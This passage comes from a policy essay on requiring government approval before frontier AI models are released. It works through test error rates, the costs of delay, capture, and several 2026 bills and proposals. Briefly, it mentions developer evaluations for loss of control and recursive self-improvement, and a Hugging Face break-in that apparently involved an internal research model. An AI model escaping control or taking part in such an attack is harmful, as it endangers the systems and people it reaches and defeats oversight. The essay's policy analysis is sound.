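Frontier AI suits this process in some ways. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few applications to study, and developers already work in similar stages. But an aircraft regulator can learn from decades of crashes, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could do serious harm. *Certified Safe* admits this and cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the study of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell. Even with a complete list, a developer might have no reliable test for some of the items.

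Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises the same problem with the policy blueprint OpenAI published in June. Under the blueprint, developers would evaluate their models for loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, but Khan finds no agreed way to measure either. Legal definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

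Supporters of approval reply that requiring it would help produce the missing knowledge, because a developer that needs consent has a reason to share what it knows. In a rival proposal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the main task of regulation for now is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. That favours starting with tests and disclosure, then adding a veto for each kind of danger once testers can measure it. The first veto would probably cover hacking, since the US government already has a classified benchmark for it.

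How good a test has to be is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

*P*(dangerous if flagged) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

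About six out of every seven flagged models would be safe. The premise that a regulator can tell safe models from dangerous ones depends on the 2%, 80% and 10% figures, and nobody knows their true values. The 2% may be the hardest to estimate because it concerns catastrophes that have not happened yet.

### What a delay has to prevent

Whether a 14% chance of danger justifies a block depends on the premise about delay. Suppose that holding a model back costs $1 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to customers. If the model is dangerous, the delay would prevent half the harm, because the developer would have time to improve its safeguards. With *p* for the probability of danger and *H* for the harm, blocking pays when

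*p* × 0.5 × *H* > $1 billion

The regulator should block a flagged model if the harm would be $200 billion, because blocking is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. It should allow the same model's release if the harm would be $5 billion, because blocking is then worthwhile only when *p* is above 40%. When *p* is 14%, blocking is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about $14 billion.

With the larger harm, even an untested model would be worth delaying, because its 2% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold. The test is still useful because most models pass it and can be released. A model that passes has only a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. With the smaller harm, the test would have to improve a great deal to justify delaying the models it flags. If it still caught 80% of dangerous models, it could flag no more than about 2.4% of safe ones.

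These sums count everyone's losses, but the developer might bear only some of them. If it bore $10 billion of the $200 billion harm and the whole cost of the delay, waiting would save it about $0.7 billion on average and cost it $1 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore release the flagged model, even though the delay would give society an average net gain of about $13 billion.

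Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, thinks delay would cost much more. He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers replace their models within months. If a two-month delay costs the $1 billion in the example, and the cost grows in proportion to the delay, a five-year review would cost $30 billion. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if the probability of the larger harm exceeded 30%, so the regulator should allow the flagged model's release.

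He also argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models whatever the United States does. A delay would then prevent a smaller share of the harm. If that share fell from half to 3%, blocking a flagged model would not be worthwhile even for the larger harm.

The blogger thezvi, who supports a narrow approval system for the largest models, replies that CAISI's tests have not noticeably slowed releases. But those tests could not block a release, so developers had little reason to wait for them or argue about them. GPT-5.6 is a better comparison, because officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release, which came 13 days after the limited release. A review of a few weeks therefore seems possible, at least when officials give one model their full attention.

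A legal deadline could stop reviews from taking too long. OpenAI's blueprint includes one, and lets the developer release the model if CAISI does not finish in time. Khan objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. If CAISI had too few staff, it would miss deadlines, and developers could release dangerous models before their reviews were finished.

### Capture and political abuse

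Castro's more serious objection is that technical decisions become political once a release needs the government's permission. He asks readers to imagine how the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have gone if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. The example is a good one because the dispute was over contract terms, not a safety test.

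Industry could also turn the power to its own advantage. When Amodei called in June for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules for its own benefit, as David Sacks had earlier. Khan warns that compulsory tests and audits could make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier. A regulator that keeps updating its standards is also open to influence from whichever company understands the technology best.

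The main reply is that American officials already block releases, but without rules. ARI describes the June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI as a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes prior approval but thinks that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. thezvi concludes that Congress should write a narrow procedure that is hard to abuse. This argument is persuasive only if the new procedure replaces the informal one. If Congress created a veto but left the Commerce Department free to send letters like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5, developers would have to satisfy both the new procedure and the department.

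Anthropic has drafted a bill that tries to prevent this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October Politico report, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend one. The draft seems to rule out a repeat of the Fable 5 order, though a court might treat an export licence as a separate matter.

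The company's June framework lists three possible safeguards:

- The agency would have to sue to get a remedy. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it.
- It could act only on specified violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could get a quick review in court.

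These limits would restrain a hostile official but also slow down a well-meaning one. An agency that cannot use its own judgement must rely on the evaluators, and the draft bill would let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The framework suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Without a rule like this, the plan protects better against political abuse than against capture by developers.

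The draft also restricts judges to stopping models that pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The flagged model in the example has a 14% chance of doing $200 billion of harm, but a judge might well decide that this risk was not imminent. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports the objection that Anthropic would be among the companies its own bill regulates. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act.

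Any blocking power would probably be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that licensing could keep dangerous models off the market, but predicts challenges based on the First Amendment's protection of speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. Castro's comparison of AI models with publishing illustrates the speech argument. The government could answer that it was blocking a model because it was a tool for breaking into computers, not because of the opinions it expressed.

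### Powers short of approval

Most of the proposals of 2026 stop short of making every frontier model wait for consent:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI would test models but could not block them | – |
| Compulsory audits | Nobody | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
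| FRONTIER Act (House) | The federal government | When a deployment is dangerous |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government | When a model is unsafe |
| *Certified Safe* | A new regulator | Before training and before release |

Audits are the mildest option. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants to make them compulsory for all frontier developers. Its policy director, Nat Purser, argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. This is a good reason not to leave the checking to developers, but it will make auditing harder too.

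Audits without a veto work better when combined with liability. In the example, the developer ignored the flag because it would bear only $10 billion of the harm. If the auditor had given it a written warning, victims could use the warning in court as evidence of carelessness. If the developer expected to bear more than about $14 billion, it would wait without being ordered to. Khan says OpenAI's blueprint rules out blanket immunity for severe harm but covers liability in a single principle, which leaves lawmakers to write the standard.

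Anthropic supported state laws that require disclosure, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Some senators seem to agree. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would also override state AI laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides those laws before federal testers have working methods, there could be years in which neither system works.

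The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the government intervene only after something had gone wrong. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, whereas the EU's AI Act has no daily penalties. Unlike a requirement for approval before release, a shutdown power doesn't delay safe models, but it comes too late if the first incident is catastrophic.

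### What a block would miss

A power to block releases does not stop a developer from using a blocked model inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the research model behind most of that attack. A blocking power could even encourage internal use, since a developer that cannot sell its best model may use it more to build the next one.

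Earlier checks would help. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training, although it expects that some companies might deploy models internally in secret. Anthropic's framework would have developers report on any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The Commons committee also wants safeguards to apply during development, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

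Foreign models are harder to block. The United States could ban a Chinese company from selling a dangerous model to Americans, but not from offering it to everyone else, including people who might attack American computers. Castro concludes that a block would burden American companies for little gain in safety. The gain depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. If a comparable foreign model is six months away, a two-month block could still give hospitals and banks time to repair their software. With the larger harm in the example, a delay has to prevent only about 4% of the harm to be worthwhile.

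Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them, as Lawfare explains, so the developer cannot undo the release. This makes prior approval more valuable for an open-weight model than for one the developer could later switch off. But thieves can also copy an unpublished model, because a trained model is in effect a single computer file. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the regulator check a company's security before training starts.

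Even a successful block would be temporary. The plan in *Certified Safe* covers only models that take a very large amount of computing to train, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. On a common test of knowledge, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If a small company can match a blocked model three years later without reaching the threshold, the block gives everyone else three years to prepare, and the regulator will need to set a new threshold within that time.
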